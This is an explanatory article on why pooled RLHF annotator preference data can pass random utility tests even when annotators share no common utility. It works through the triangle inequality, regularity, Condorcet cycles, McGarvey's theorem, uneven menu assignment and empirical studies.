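# Why pooled annotator data can pass random utility tests without any shared utility

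## What does a random utility test check, and what is pooled annotator data?

Economists and psychologists run random utility tests on records of the share of people who picked each option from each set they saw. A test checks whether a population of consistent choosers could have produced those shares. A consistent chooser has a ranking of the options and always picks the highest-ranked one on offer. The test sets no limit on how much rankings can differ between choosers.

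Developers of language models collect records of the same kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then uses the scores to train the language model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this procedure, which is that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting labels are noisy observations of a common truth. A dataset can pass a random utility test without meeting this assumption, because the test checks whether each chooser is consistent, not whether choosers agree with each other.

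In a small example, a hundred annotators compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Of these annotators, 84 prefer A to B, 58 prefer B to C, and 61 prefer A to C. The developer keeps the three totals and discards the record of who chose what.

The set of options an annotator sees at one time is a *menu*; here every menu is a pair. The share of times an option is chosen from a menu is its *choice probability*, so p(A,B) = 0.84 and p(B,A) = 0.16. A *ranking* orders all three answers without ties, so there are six possible rankings. The three totals are *pooled data*, which merge many annotators' choices into one set of frequencies that doesn't show who made which choice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the pooled figure as the plain average of each annotator's probability of preferring one answer to the other.

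Such pooling is common. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably include rater identities. Developers usually hope to find a *shared utility* in the totals, a single scoring of the answers that all the annotators hold, so that their labels differ only because of noise. The standard preference model assumes that one exists, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

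### Random utility models

A random utility model is a probability distribution over rankings. It gives each ranking a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to one. An option's predicted share on a menu is the sum of the weights of all the rankings that place it above everything else on that menu. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) uses this definition. Others describe a distribution over utility functions, which is equivalent here because a chooser who picks the option with the highest utility uses only the order of the utilities.

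*Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2018) mentions two readings of the distribution. It can describe one person whose taste varies from moment to moment, so that each choice draws a fresh ranking. It can also describe many people with fixed tastes, and the weight on a ranking is then the fraction of the population that holds it. A 60% share for A over B might mean everybody picks A six times in ten, or six people in ten always pick A.

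Psychologists often treat random utility as a hypothesis about one person and design their experiments to test it. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues had 141 participants choose among five lotteries. Each participant faced all 26 menus of two or more lotteries, six times each. The researchers found strong evidence against random utility for four participants. For most of the others, the data favoured it, though moderately at best. These results are about individuals because the researchers tested each participant's choices separately. When a developer runs the same calculation on pooled labels, it is natural to interpret the result as being about a population.

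Both readings require the same distribution for every menu. For a single person, this means the menu must not change the person's taste. For annotators, it also means the people who compared A with B and those who compared B with C must be samples from the same population. If a vendor sends one pair to one country and the next pair to another, the totals can fail the test even though every annotator is consistent.

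### Running the test

Write w(ABC) for the weight on the ranking that puts A first, B second and C third, and likewise for the other five. Three of the six rankings place A above B, so their weights must add up to p(A,B). The other two pairs work the same way:

- w(ABC) + w(ACB) + w(CAB) = 0.84
- w(ABC) + w(BAC) + w(BCA) = 0.58
- w(ABC) + w(ACB) + w(BAC) = 0.61

The six weights must also be non-negative and add up to one. Finding weights that meet all these linear conditions is a linear program, a standard problem that ordinary software can solve. The data pass if a solution exists; otherwise, no population of consistent choosers could have produced them. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) proves this equivalence for consumer demand. In its version, the columns of a matrix list the possible consistent types, and the data pass if some non-negative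 mix of the columns equals the observed shares.

The totals in the example are real, although the options were snacks. They come from an experiment by Clithero (2018), with KitKat as A, M&M's as B and fruit snacks as C. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives a set of weights that reproduces them. Other weights do so as well:

| Ranking | Si's solution (per 100 people) | Another solution (per 100 people) |
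|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 58 | 42 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 23 | 39 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 0 |

In both columns, 84 people put A above B, 58 put B above C and 61 put A above C. But nobody in Si's population likes B best, while 16 people in the other population do. The linear program has six unknowns and four equations, so when the data pass, it normally has a range of solutions. A pass shows that some population fits the data, but not which population the annotators form. Kitamura and Stoye make the same point about demand data, where many different distributions of taste lead to identical purchases.

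Observed frequencies also carry sampling error, so a dataset can fall slightly outside the permitted region even when the population behind it is consistent. Researchers therefore measure the distance from the observed shares to the nearest set of shares that a random utility model can produce, then test whether chance could explain that distance. When Kitamura and Stoye applied their test to British household spending, the estimated shares fell outside the region, but not by a statistically significant amount.

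The calculation grows quickly because n options have n! rankings, which is 120 for five options and about 6.2 billion for thirteen. Chang and colleagues estimate that storing those 6.2 billion takes roughly 60 gigabytes if the data contain only pairs. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to stay fast as the number of options grows. A better formulation can still help a good deal, and theirs cut the time for a full statistical test on a dataset with 25 options from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

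### Conditions one can check by hand

For small cases a few inequalities replace the linear program. With pairs, the main one is the *triangle inequality*. Consider the three statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A". No ranking can satisfy all three, because they form a circle, and no ranking can violate all three, because that would be the same circle in reverse. So everyone in the population agrees with either one or two of the statements, and the average number must lie between one and two:

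1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

For the snack totals the sum is 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which passes.

Si also gives a triple that fails: p(A,B) = 0.65, p(B,C) = 0.65 and p(A,C) = 0.1. Here p(C,A) is 0.9, so the sum is 2.2. If 65% of people put A above B and 65% put B above C, at least 30% must do both and therefore put A above C, but in this triple only 10% do.

A triple can fail the test even when its majorities look orderly. Another of Si's triples has p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.9 and p(A,C) = 0.6. The majorities rank A first, then B, then C, yet the sum is again 2.2. At least 80% of a consistent population would have to prefer A to C, but A was chosen over C only 60% of the time. Si's explanation is that A and C are hard to compare, so even a person who ranks A above C picks between them almost at random. A failure is therefore a sign that something besides stable rankings drives the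 choices, because disagreement alone can't cause one.

Choices from larger menus add constraints to the test. Suppose the hundred annotators also see all three answers at once and pick the best. Anyone who picks A from the full menu ranks it above both B and C, and so would also pick it over either one alone. Adding an option to a menu can therefore never raise the share of an option already there. This condition is called *regularity*. In the running example, it caps B's share of the full menu at 16 people, since only 16 prefer B to A, and caps C's share at 39. That leaves at least 45 for A. If only 40 annotators chose A from the three, the data would fail the test, even though the pairwise totals are unchanged and pass on their own.

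People do violate regularity. The best-documented case is the asymmetric dominance effect, or decoy effect. When a shop adds an option that is plainly worse than one product but not plainly worse than a rival product, the first product's share goes up. McCausland and colleagues cite a survey that found the effect highly robust.

Regularity is sufficient as well as necessary when there are three options. From four options on, it leaves some impossible patterns standing, and the complete list of conditions is the one that Block and Marschak published in 1960. Write p(A; ABC) for A's share when the menu is A, B and C. With four options A, B, C and D, one of the Block–Marschak inequalities is

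p(A; AB) − p(A; ABC) − p(A; ABD) + p(A; ABCD) ≥ 0

The expression starts with everyone who prefers A to B, subtracts those who also prefer A to C and those who also prefer A to D, and then adds back the people subtracted twice. This leaves the share of people who rank C and D above A, and A above B, which cannot be negative. Every other inequality in the family has the same form. For some option and some menu that contains it, the alternating sum equals the share of people who rank the option first in that menu but below everything outside it. Block and Marschak showed that every random utility model satisfies these inequalities. Falmagne proved the converse in 1978. If choice probabilities are known for every menu and all the inequalities hold, some random utility model reproduces the data exactly.

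Random utility implies regularity, and regularity implies the triangle inequality, but neither converse holds in general. Annotator data mostly allow a test of only the triangle inequality, the weakest of the three, because the labels come in pairs. Even when annotators rank a whole slate of answers, as Halpern and colleagues note, developers often convert the ranking into pairwise labels before training. Regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities can't be tested on pairs alone because they involve choices from larger menus. For up to five options, pairwise data are consistent with random utility exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequalities, a result that Stoye credits to Dridi (1980). For six or more options, further inequalities are needed, and mathematicians have found it hard to list them all, so the practical test is the linear program.

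### The fixed-score model and its borrowed name

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "random utility model" for a narrower model in which each option has one score. On each occasion, the chooser perceives each option's score plus random noise and picks the option with the higher total. The noise terms are independent and identically distributed. *Fixed-score model* is a better name, since the scores are the same for everyone and only the noise varies.

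Several papers use the name in the narrower sense. Halpern and colleagues describe the random utility model as one in which the probability of preferring one answer to another increases with the difference between their rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives each annotator a utility, adds noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) and calls the result the standard random utility model. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, uses the name for a related model in which every outcome has its own mean and variance. Other papers distinguish the two senses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, by Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), defines the broad class first and then criticises its most popular member for assuming that all users share one universal utility function.

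Every fixed-score model is a random utility model in the broad sense, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order. But not every random utility model is a fixed-score model, as the snack totals show. If the totals came from one scale of scores, A would have to beat C by more than it beats B, since C is lower on the scale than B. Instead, A gets 84% against B and only 61% against C. No fixed-score model allows this, yet the totals pass the random utility test. They violate strong stochastic transitivity, one of a family of stricter conditions. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) explains that such transitivity follows from assuming that the noise is independent and identically distributed.

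Mixing up the two senses leads to errors in both directions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, tests the choices of several language models against that condition, and finds significant violations for every combination of model and dataset. These violations are good evidence against fixed scores but no evidence against random utility in the broad sense, which includes mixtures of several latent orderings, the alternative in the paper's title. The opposite error is more tempting for someone who trains reward models. When a dataset passes the broad test, the analyst remembers "random utility" as the model with one score per answer and concludes that the annotators share a utility, which the test does not check.

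### How a reward model uses the totals

Most reward models rest on one particular fixed-score model, the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, it says that

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Gumbel noise produces exactly this curve. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

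To fit the model, a developer pools the labels from all annotators. For each label, the reward model's current scores imply a probability that an annotator would make that choice. The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training adjusts the scores to minimize it. The loss formula does not include which annotator gave each label.

The snack totals don't fit it well. An 84% preference for A over B requires a lead of about 1.66, and a 58% preference for B over C requires about 0.32. These leads add, so A should lead C by 1.98 and be preferred 88% of the time, but the observed figure is 61%. Training would still return three scores, but they would be a compromise that doesn't match the observed shares, while either of the two populations in the table matches all three shares exactly.

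## Why does any mixture of consistent annotators pass?

If every annotator is consistent and each menu goes to a representative sample of them, the pooled choice probabilities pass the random utility test, however sharply the annotators' rankings conflict. This is because pooling averages the annotators' choice probabilities, and an average of random utility models is another random utility model.

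### The proof

An annotator who always ranks A first, B second and C third has p(A,B) = 1, p(B,C) = 1 and p(C,A) = 0, which is the point (1, 1, 0) in three-dimensional space. Each of the other five rankings also gives a point of zeros and ones, so the six rankings occupy six of the eight corners of a cube. The two empty corners are (1, 1, 1), which would mean preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and (0, 0, 0), which would mean the reverse preferences.

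A random utility model puts nonnegative weights on the rankings, so the data it can produce are the weighted averages of the six corners. These averages fill the cube except for a piece cut off at each empty corner, and the two cuts correspond to the two halves of the triangle inequality. The region is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its points. Pooled data are an average of the annotators' points, each weighted by the fraction of the labels that annotator supplied, so the pool lies inside the region too.

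The same argument works for any number of answers, for menus of any size, and for annotators whose own rankings vary from day to day. Let wᵢ(R) be the probability that annotator i holds ranking R when she makes a choice. For an annotator who never changes her mind, one ranking has probability 1. Let λᵢ be her fraction of the labels. The pooled share of option x on menu M is then

P(x; M) = Σᵢ λᵢ × [the sum of wᵢ(R) over all rankings R that put x first in M]

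The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so one can add over annotators first:

P(x; M) = the sum of W(R) over all rankings R that put x first in M, where W(R) = Σᵢ λᵢ wᵢ(R)

The new weights W(R) can't be negative, and they add up to one because the λᵢ do. So they form a probability distribution over rankings that reproduces every pooled share, which is the definition of a random utility model.

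The proof never compares one annotator's ranking with another's. Suppose half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, so the halves disagree about every pair. Every pooled share is then 0.5, and the sum in the triangle inequality is 1.5, in the middle of the permitted range.

A mixture of annotators with noisy judgments also passes if the noise takes a suitable form. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, for example, each annotator follows their own fixed-score model, so the pool passes however much their utilities differ.

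Si generalizes this reasoning. The pooled data that a theory of individual choice allows consist of everything the theory permits one person to do, plus all weighted averages of those behaviors. Averaging adds nothing for random utility, because the set of permitted behaviors is already convex, but it adds a good deal for fixed-score models, including the snack totals, which no single scale of scores could produce.

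### Majorities that run in a circle

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described the standard example of data that passes without a shared utility. Applied to annotators, the example has three equal groups, each holding a different ranking from the table.

| Ranking held by a third of the annotators | Choice from A and B | Choice from B and C | Choice from C and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
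| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Pooled result** | **2/3 choose A** | **2/3 choose B** | **2/3 choose C** |

Two-thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scoring of the answers can represent this *majority cycle*, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Yet each annotator is consistent, and p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is exactly 2, the largest value the triangle inequality allows, so the data pass.

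They would also pass if the data included choices from the full menu. Each answer is the favourite of one group, so each gets a third of the choices when annotators see all three. A also gets a third against C, so its share of the full menu is no higher, and the same holds for the other answers in turn. Regularity therefore holds too, though only with equality in these comparisons.

Because the sum of these totals is at its maximum, we can infer more about the population from them than from the snack totals. A consistent annotator can agree with at most two of the three statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so an average of exactly two means that everybody agrees with two of them. Only the three rankings in the table do so, and solving for their weights gives one-third each. The linear program therefore has a single solution, and the data pass the test even though every random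 utility explanation of them splits the weight equally between three rankings with different favourites.

The triple of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 is the reverse case, since its majorities form a consistent order but it fails the random utility test. Difficulty in comparing A with C can explain this triple, but Si points out that it could not make one person choose in a circle. Differences between people can produce the circle but not this triple. Checking whether the majorities in pooled labels form a consistent order is therefore not the same as testing for random utility.

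The test does limit how large the majorities in a cycle can be. If 70% preferred A to B, 70% preferred B to C and 70% preferred C to A, the sum would be 2.1 and the data would fail. To pass, a cycle of three answers must have at least one majority of two-thirds or less.

Longer cycles allow larger majorities if annotators compare only neighbouring answers. Suppose ten answers are arranged in a circle and ten equal groups of annotators rank them in the same direction, each starting at a different answer. Each group prefers every answer to the next one around the circle, except its last, which it ranks below its first. So 90% of annotators prefer each answer to the next, all the way round, and these data also pass.

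### Any pattern of majorities can pass

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proves a general result that includes majority cycles as a special case. For any list of answers and any choice of winner for each pair, some group of people with consistent rankings will produce exactly those winners by majority vote.

The proof is a construction that uses two voters for each pair. Suppose the answers are A, B, C and D, and A should beat B. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives the two rankings needed in this case:

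- A, B, C, D
- D, C, A, B

Both voters prefer A to B but disagree about every other pair. One ranks A and B above C and D, while the other ranks them below, and they order C and D differently. Adding these two voters to a group raises A's margin over B by two and leaves every other margin unchanged.

Four answers make six pairs, so repeating the step for each pair takes twelve voters. On any pair, the two voters added for it both back the intended winner and the other ten split evenly, so the intended winner gets seven of the twelve votes, or 58%. This holds even if the intended winners form several cycles.

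For three answers where the intended winners are A over B, B over C and C over A, the construction needs six voters. Two rank the answers ABC, two rank them BCA and two rank them CAB. This is Condorcet's example with two people in each group.

McGarvey's theorem means that if a developer recorded only which answer the majority preferred in each comparison, and discarded the percentages, a random utility test could never reject the data. Pairwise data can fail the test only because of the sizes of the majorities.

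The basic construction produces small majorities when there are many answers. With ten answers there are 45 pairs and 90 voters, and each intended winner gets 46 votes, or about 51%. Debord's refinement controls the relative sizes of the majorities by using more copies of a pair's two voters where a larger lead is wanted. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) sets out both versions. Debord's version implies that if the winners' leads over 50% add up to no more than 50 percentage points across all the pairs, some consistent population produces exactly those shares. Condorcet's example just meets this condition, with three leads of 16⅔ points. Data with a larger total may pass or fail, depending on how the leads fit together.

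Larger majorities are often possible with a better choice of rankings. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) cites earlier results showing that, for up to seven answers, any pattern that contains a cycle can have majorities of at least two-thirds on every pair at once. With eight answers, 96 patterns can reach only 65% on every pair.

McGarvey's method also uses more voters than necessary. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns reduced the number from n(n − 1) to n + 2 in 1959, or from 90 voters to 12 for ten answers. Later work reduced it to the order of n/log n.

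Even small panels can therefore produce many different results. Three voters are enough to produce every pattern of majority winners on up to seven answers. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show by computer search that five voters are enough for up to twelve answers, even if every majority has to be three votes to two. Some patterns on 22 answers need more than five voters. So a developer who asks five people to compare a dozen answers could, in principle, get any set of pairwise winners, even if all five people are consistent.

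### Which conditions survive pooling

The proof for random utility relies on the test's conditions being linear. If a linear inequality holds for each annotator, it also holds for their average. For example, if every annotator is at least as likely to choose A from the pair A and B as from the full menu, the same is true of their average, so regularity holds for the pool. The triangle inequality and the Block–Marschak inequalities hold for the pool for the same reason.

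McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) sort the common conditions this way in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*. The transitivity conditions in the table all apply when p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one-half.

| Condition | What it requires | If every annotator meets it, must the pool? |
|---|---|---|
| Random utility | One distribution over rankings reproduces all the shares | Yes |
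| Regularity | Adding options to a menu never raises the share of an option already there | Yes |
| Triangle inequality | p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) lies between 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | p(x,z) is at least one-half | No |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p(x,z) is at least the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z) | No |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(x,z) is at least the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z) | No |
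| Multiplicative inequality | An option's share of two menus combined is at least the product of its shares of each | No |

Condorcet's three groups violate all three forms of transitivity. Each annotator satisfies even the strong form, but in the pool p(A,B) and p(B,C) are two-thirds while p(A,C) is only one-third. Milder disagreement can violate only the strong form. If 60% of the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them C, A, B, then p(A,B) = 1 while p(B,C) and p(A,C) are both 0.6. This satisfies the weak and moderate forms, but the strong form would require everybody to prefer A to C. The snack totals also violate only the strong form, because their 61% for A over C is above 58% but below 84%.

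The multiplicative inequality fails to survive because it multiplies shares together, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Every fixed-score model satisfies this inequality, since it follows from independent noise. McCausland and colleagues give an example with two people:

- The first always puts C last and is equally likely to rank A or B first.
- The second always puts A last and is equally likely to rank B or C first.

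Each person's choices satisfy the inequality, but the equally pooled choices violate it. B's pooled share is 3/4 against A and 3/4 against C, so B should get at least 9/16 of the choices from the full menu, but it gets 1/2.

If pooled data violate regularity or the triangle inequality, and neither sampling error nor uneven assignment explains the violation, at least one annotator must violate the same condition. Pooling alone can cause violations of stochastic transitivity or the multiplicative inequality, so these don't show that any individual annotator violates them.

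McCausland and colleagues also tested these conditions on a real population. They asked 1,042 Canadian adults to choose among pizzas, paintings, phone plans and other things, in 32 sets of five options. About forty people saw each menu. Each set alone gave only weak evidence on random utility and regularity, but the evidence was fairly consistent across the 32 sets and quite favourable overall. Results were more mixed for conditions that pooling doesn't preserve. The data strongly supported strong stochastic transitivity for some sets and gave very strong evidence against it for another, in which the options were ways to divide a donation between charities. For the multiplicative inequality, the results ranged from moderate support to strong rejection.

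Majority cycles were not prominent in these data. For most sets of options, there was weak evidence for weak stochastic transitivity, and any evidence against it was slight. Condorcet's example and McGarvey's theorem show that consistent people could produce majority cycles, but real disagreements may be far less symmetrical.

### Who labels which pair

The proof assumes that each annotator's weight λᵢ is the same on every menu. An annotator may do ten times as much work as her colleagues, because this raises her weight equally on every menu. She also does not have to see every menu, as long as menus are assigned at random. But if annotators with certain preferences are more likely to see certain menus, the shares on different menus are averages over different populations, and there may be no single distribution over rankings that reproduces them all.

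Suppose a vendor has two equally large teams, one in Leeds and one in Lagos. Everyone in Leeds ranks the answers A, B, C, and everyone in Lagos ranks them C, B, A. If the vendor assigned pairs at random, all the shares would be about 50% and the data would pass. Suppose instead that the Leeds team supplies 90% of the labels comparing A with B and B with C, while the Lagos team supplies 90% of those comparing C with A. Then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 0.9. Their sum is 2.7, above the limit of 2, although no annotator has made an inconsistent choice.

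A smaller imbalance can make the totals misleading and still pass the test. If the 90% figures were 60%, the three shares would be 0.6 and their sum 1.8, which passes. The totals would show a majority cycle even though the two teams together are evenly split on every pair. In this example, the test detects the uneven assignment only when the figure exceeds two-thirds.

Uneven assignment has this effect only when annotators disagree. If they all held the same ranking, any sample of them would give the same shares.

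Larger menus have the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria. Half the customers prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The platform adds a second sushi restaurant, which nobody wants to order from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers but only 10% of the pizza lovers. Among customers who see two restaurants, 10% order from the original sushi restaurant. Among those who see all three, 90% do. Every customer has a fixed ranking, and both figures would have been 50% if the platform had assigned the menus at random. Because it didn't, the data look like a large decoy effect and a clear violation of regularity.

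Wang proves that consistent choosers can account for any data if nothing is assumed about how people are assigned to menus. For each menu and each option on it, suppose one group of people ranks that option above everything else and sees only that menu. If each group's size matches the option's observed share, these consistent people together reproduce the data exactly. They could even produce a unanimous cycle, in which everyone who sees A and B picks A, everyone who sees B and C picks B, and everyone who sees C and A picks C. A random utility test can therefore reject consistency only if the analyst has independent grounds to believe that assignment was unrelated to preferences.

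Random assignment provides those grounds. In the Canadian experiment, McCausland and colleagues randomly divided the participants into 26 groups for each set of options and showed each group one menu. Researchers who work with existing records rely on statistical corrections. Kitamura and Stoye, for example, adjust for the possibility that households with different tastes also have different total spending, which would change the budgets they face.

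Wang offers another remedy, which uses how often each menu appeared to calculate limits on what the whole population would choose. For the delivery platform, these limits are narrow. Exactly 50% of customers would choose the original sushi place over the pizzeria, and between 45% and 50% would choose it from all three restaurants.

Pairwise labels can leave a much wider range of possibilities. Suppose that each annotator in the Leeds and Lagos example labels only one pair, and that the three pairs receive equal numbers of labels. Only a third of the annotators compared A with B, and nine-tenths of them chose A. The other two-thirds could prefer either answer, so the share of all annotators who prefer A to B could be anywhere from 30% to about 97%.

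## How easily does pooled data pass, even when annotators contradict themselves?

Pooled pairwise labels pass random utility tests very easily. The conditions rule out only lopsided combinations of choice shares, and disagreement between annotators tends to make the shares more even. Many preference datasets also lack the comparisons that could produce a failure. A pool can pass even if every annotator's choices form a cycle.

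### How much the triangle inequality excludes

Suppose someone invents data for three answers by drawing p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The three numbers form a point in the cube described earlier, and the data fails only if that point lands in one of the two pyramids cut off at the empty corners. Each pyramid has a volume of 1/6, so together they take up a third of the cube. Data invented this way therefore passes two-thirds of the time, even though it isn't based on any preferences.

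Randomly generated shares are less likely to pass when there are more answers and every pair has a share. Five answers make ten triples, and all ten must satisfy the triangle inequality. Two of them, ABC and ADE, have no pair in common, so the chance that both pass is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, and the chance that all ten pass is lower still. With seven answers, there are seven triples of which no two have a pair in common, so the chance that every triple passes is below 6%.

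Pooled labels pass more easily because their shares are usually moderate. If all three shares lie between 1/3 and 2/3, their sum must lie between 1 and 2, whichever option wins each pair. The triangle inequalities are the complete test for pairwise data on up to five options, so a dataset of that size with no majority above two-thirds can't fail. The guarantee doesn't extend to eight options, where some patterns of majorities can't reach two-thirds on every pair at once under random utility.

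Disagreement pulls shares towards one-half, which can hide errors that would show up in a unanimous pool. Suppose every annotator ranks the answers A, B, C and labels two of the pairs perfectly, but 10% of the labels comparing A with C are mistakes. Then p(A,B) and p(B,C) are 1 and p(C,A) is 0.1, so the sum is 2.1, which is over the limit of 2, and the data fail. Now suppose a fraction d of the annotators hold the reverse ranking and make mistakes at the same rate. The sum becomes 2.1 − 1.2d, which drops to 2 when d is one-twelfth. So if at least one annotator in twelve holds the reverse ranking, the data pass, even though the mistakes are just as frequent.

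Pooled shares were moderate in the Canadian experiment by McCausland and colleagues. Their statistical model has a parameter that equals 2 when a pairwise share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and rises as shares cluster around one-half. The parameter's median estimate ranged from 5.6 to 17.4 across the 32 sets of options, which corresponds to shares with a standard deviation of 12 to 19 percentage points around one-half. These estimates were much higher than those from earlier experiments on single people, as expected when averaging over people with different tastes.

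As a result, the triangle inequality tested almost nothing. The researchers measured evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predicted the data. One model allowed any choice probabilities, and the other allowed only those that satisfy a given condition. The Bayes factor here is the condition's probability after seeing the data divided by its probability before, so it can't exceed one divided by the earlier probability.

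The version of the model that predicted best for nearly all the sets gave the triangle inequality a prior probability of about 94%. The Bayes factor could therefore be at most 1.06, and most sets came very close to that limit. Even a version that treated the shares on different menus as unrelated gave it a prior probability of about 49%, which limits the factor to about 2. McCausland and colleagues conclude that the triangle inequality will be of little use as an empirical test in many settings, even if it makes sense for populations.

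### Comparisons that form no loop

Many preference datasets pass for a simpler reason, which is that their comparisons form no closed loop. If each answer is a dot and a line joins any two answers that annotators compared, data with no closed loop pass whatever the labels are.

Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. For each compared pair, we toss a biased coin that picks each answer as often as the annotators did. The tosses might put A above B and C above B, for example. Because the compared pairs form no loop, the results can't contradict each other, so some ranking always agrees with all of them. Repeating the tosses many times gives a distribution over rankings that reproduces how often annotators chose each answer in each pair. This distribution is a random utility model. The argument works for any number of answers as long as the compared pairs form no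 loop, even if annotators chose their labels at random.

The simplest kind of RLHF dataset has two responses to each prompt and one label for each pair. If we draw responses as dots and comparisons as lines, this dataset is a large number of separate lines, because responses to different prompts are never compared. Even a million such labels can't fail a random utility test. The results also can't fail if a developer compares every candidate answer with the same reference answer, since all the lines meet at a single dot.

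A loop needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with labels for all three pairs. Longer loops are possible if annotators compare only neighbours, but they are weaker tests. In a single loop of n responses, the shares must add up to between 1 and n − 1, and random draws pass with probability 1 − 2/n!. That is 67% for three responses, 92% for four and 98% for five.

Loops also appear when annotators rank a whole set of answers and the developer converts each ranking into pairs. But these data can't fail a random utility test either, provided the developer keeps all the pairs. Each annotator gave a ranking, so the pooled pairs are an average of rankings. Annotators can contradict themselves only when they judge the pairs separately.

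### Sorting responses into categories

An analyst with only two responses per prompt can create loops by sorting the responses into categories. If the categories are refusals, brief answers and detailed answers, each pair of categories will be compared on many prompts, and the three shares form a triangle. The result depends on which responses the analyst puts in each category.

Consistent annotators can fail such a test even if they agree about everything. Suppose they all rank polite refusals first, then brief answers, then detailed answers, then curt refusals. Suppose also that every refusal paired with a brief answer is polite, and every refusal paired with a detailed answer is curt. Then refusals always beat brief answers, brief answers always beat detailed ones, and detailed answers always beat refusals. The three win rates sum to 3, the largest possible violation.

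*Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) identifies two conditions, either of which prevents this. One is that the mix of items within a category doesn't change with the menu. If half of the refusals were polite in both kinds of comparison, refusals would win 50% of the time against each of the other categories and the sum would be exactly 2. The other is that the items in a category are next to each other in everybody's ranking, so it doesn't matter which of them appears. Annotators who rank both kinds of refusal above everything else would meet this condition.

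If neither condition holds, the analyst can learn very little about consistency from the category test. The categories form a loop, but the individual responses do not, and nobody compared three responses with one another. Consistent annotators could therefore have produced any category shares.

Grouping can also bias estimates of the options' utilities. Liao and colleagues simulated choices from a model with known utilities, grouped some of the options and estimated the utilities from the grouped data. The bias grew as the contents of the groups varied more between menus, and as the groups overlapped more in people's rankings. In some cases it reversed the estimated order of two ungrouped options.

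The opposite error also occurs. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) gives an example with four options, in which the analyst merges C and D into a single "outside option". In the full data, C gets 1/3 of the choices against A, but 1/2 when B is also on the menu. Adding B raises C's share, which violates regularity, so no random utility model fits. The merged data use only the menus with both C and D, plus the menu of A and B alone, so they leave out the two menus that showed the violation. On the menus that remain, the outside option gets 2/3 against A, 2/3 against B and 2/3 against both. The merged data pass because they match a population in which two-thirds rank the outside option first, one-third rank it last, and half of each group prefers A to B.

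### Tests on real populations

Larger menus give the data more ways to fail the test. The Canadian experiment covered every menu of two or more options from each set of five, so it could have revealed a violation of regularity or of any Block–Marschak inequality. McCausland and colleagues had designed some of the sets to provoke decoy effects and similar anomalies.

The evidence for random utility was weak in any one set but much stronger overall, because Bayes factors multiply across sets. For example, a factor of 1.5 in each of 32 sets would give a combined factor of more than 400,000. In most sets the data supported regularity slightly more than random utility, which is weak evidence against the extra conditions that random utility adds.

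With about forty people per menu, a share near one-half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so even a sizeable violation on a single menu could look like chance. The experiment is better evidence against widespread large violations than against small ones.

Kitamura and Stoye had more data for each menu. They used 26,341 observations of British household spending from 1975 to 1999, all from households with a car and at least one child. A menu was the range of goods that a household with median spending could afford at one year's prices. They divided spending into three, four or five types of goods and tested blocks of seven or eight consecutive years. In 67 of their 75 tests, the estimated shares fell outside the region that random utility allows. Yet the smallest p-value was 0.13, so sampling error could explain every violation.

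Many of the violations were tiny. In the block from 1984 to 1991, two shares that shouldn't add up to more than 1 came to 1.006. Kitamura and Stoye think this happens because budgets in nearby years can be very similar. When they are, the true shares add up to just under 1, and estimates from separate samples often add up to just over 1.

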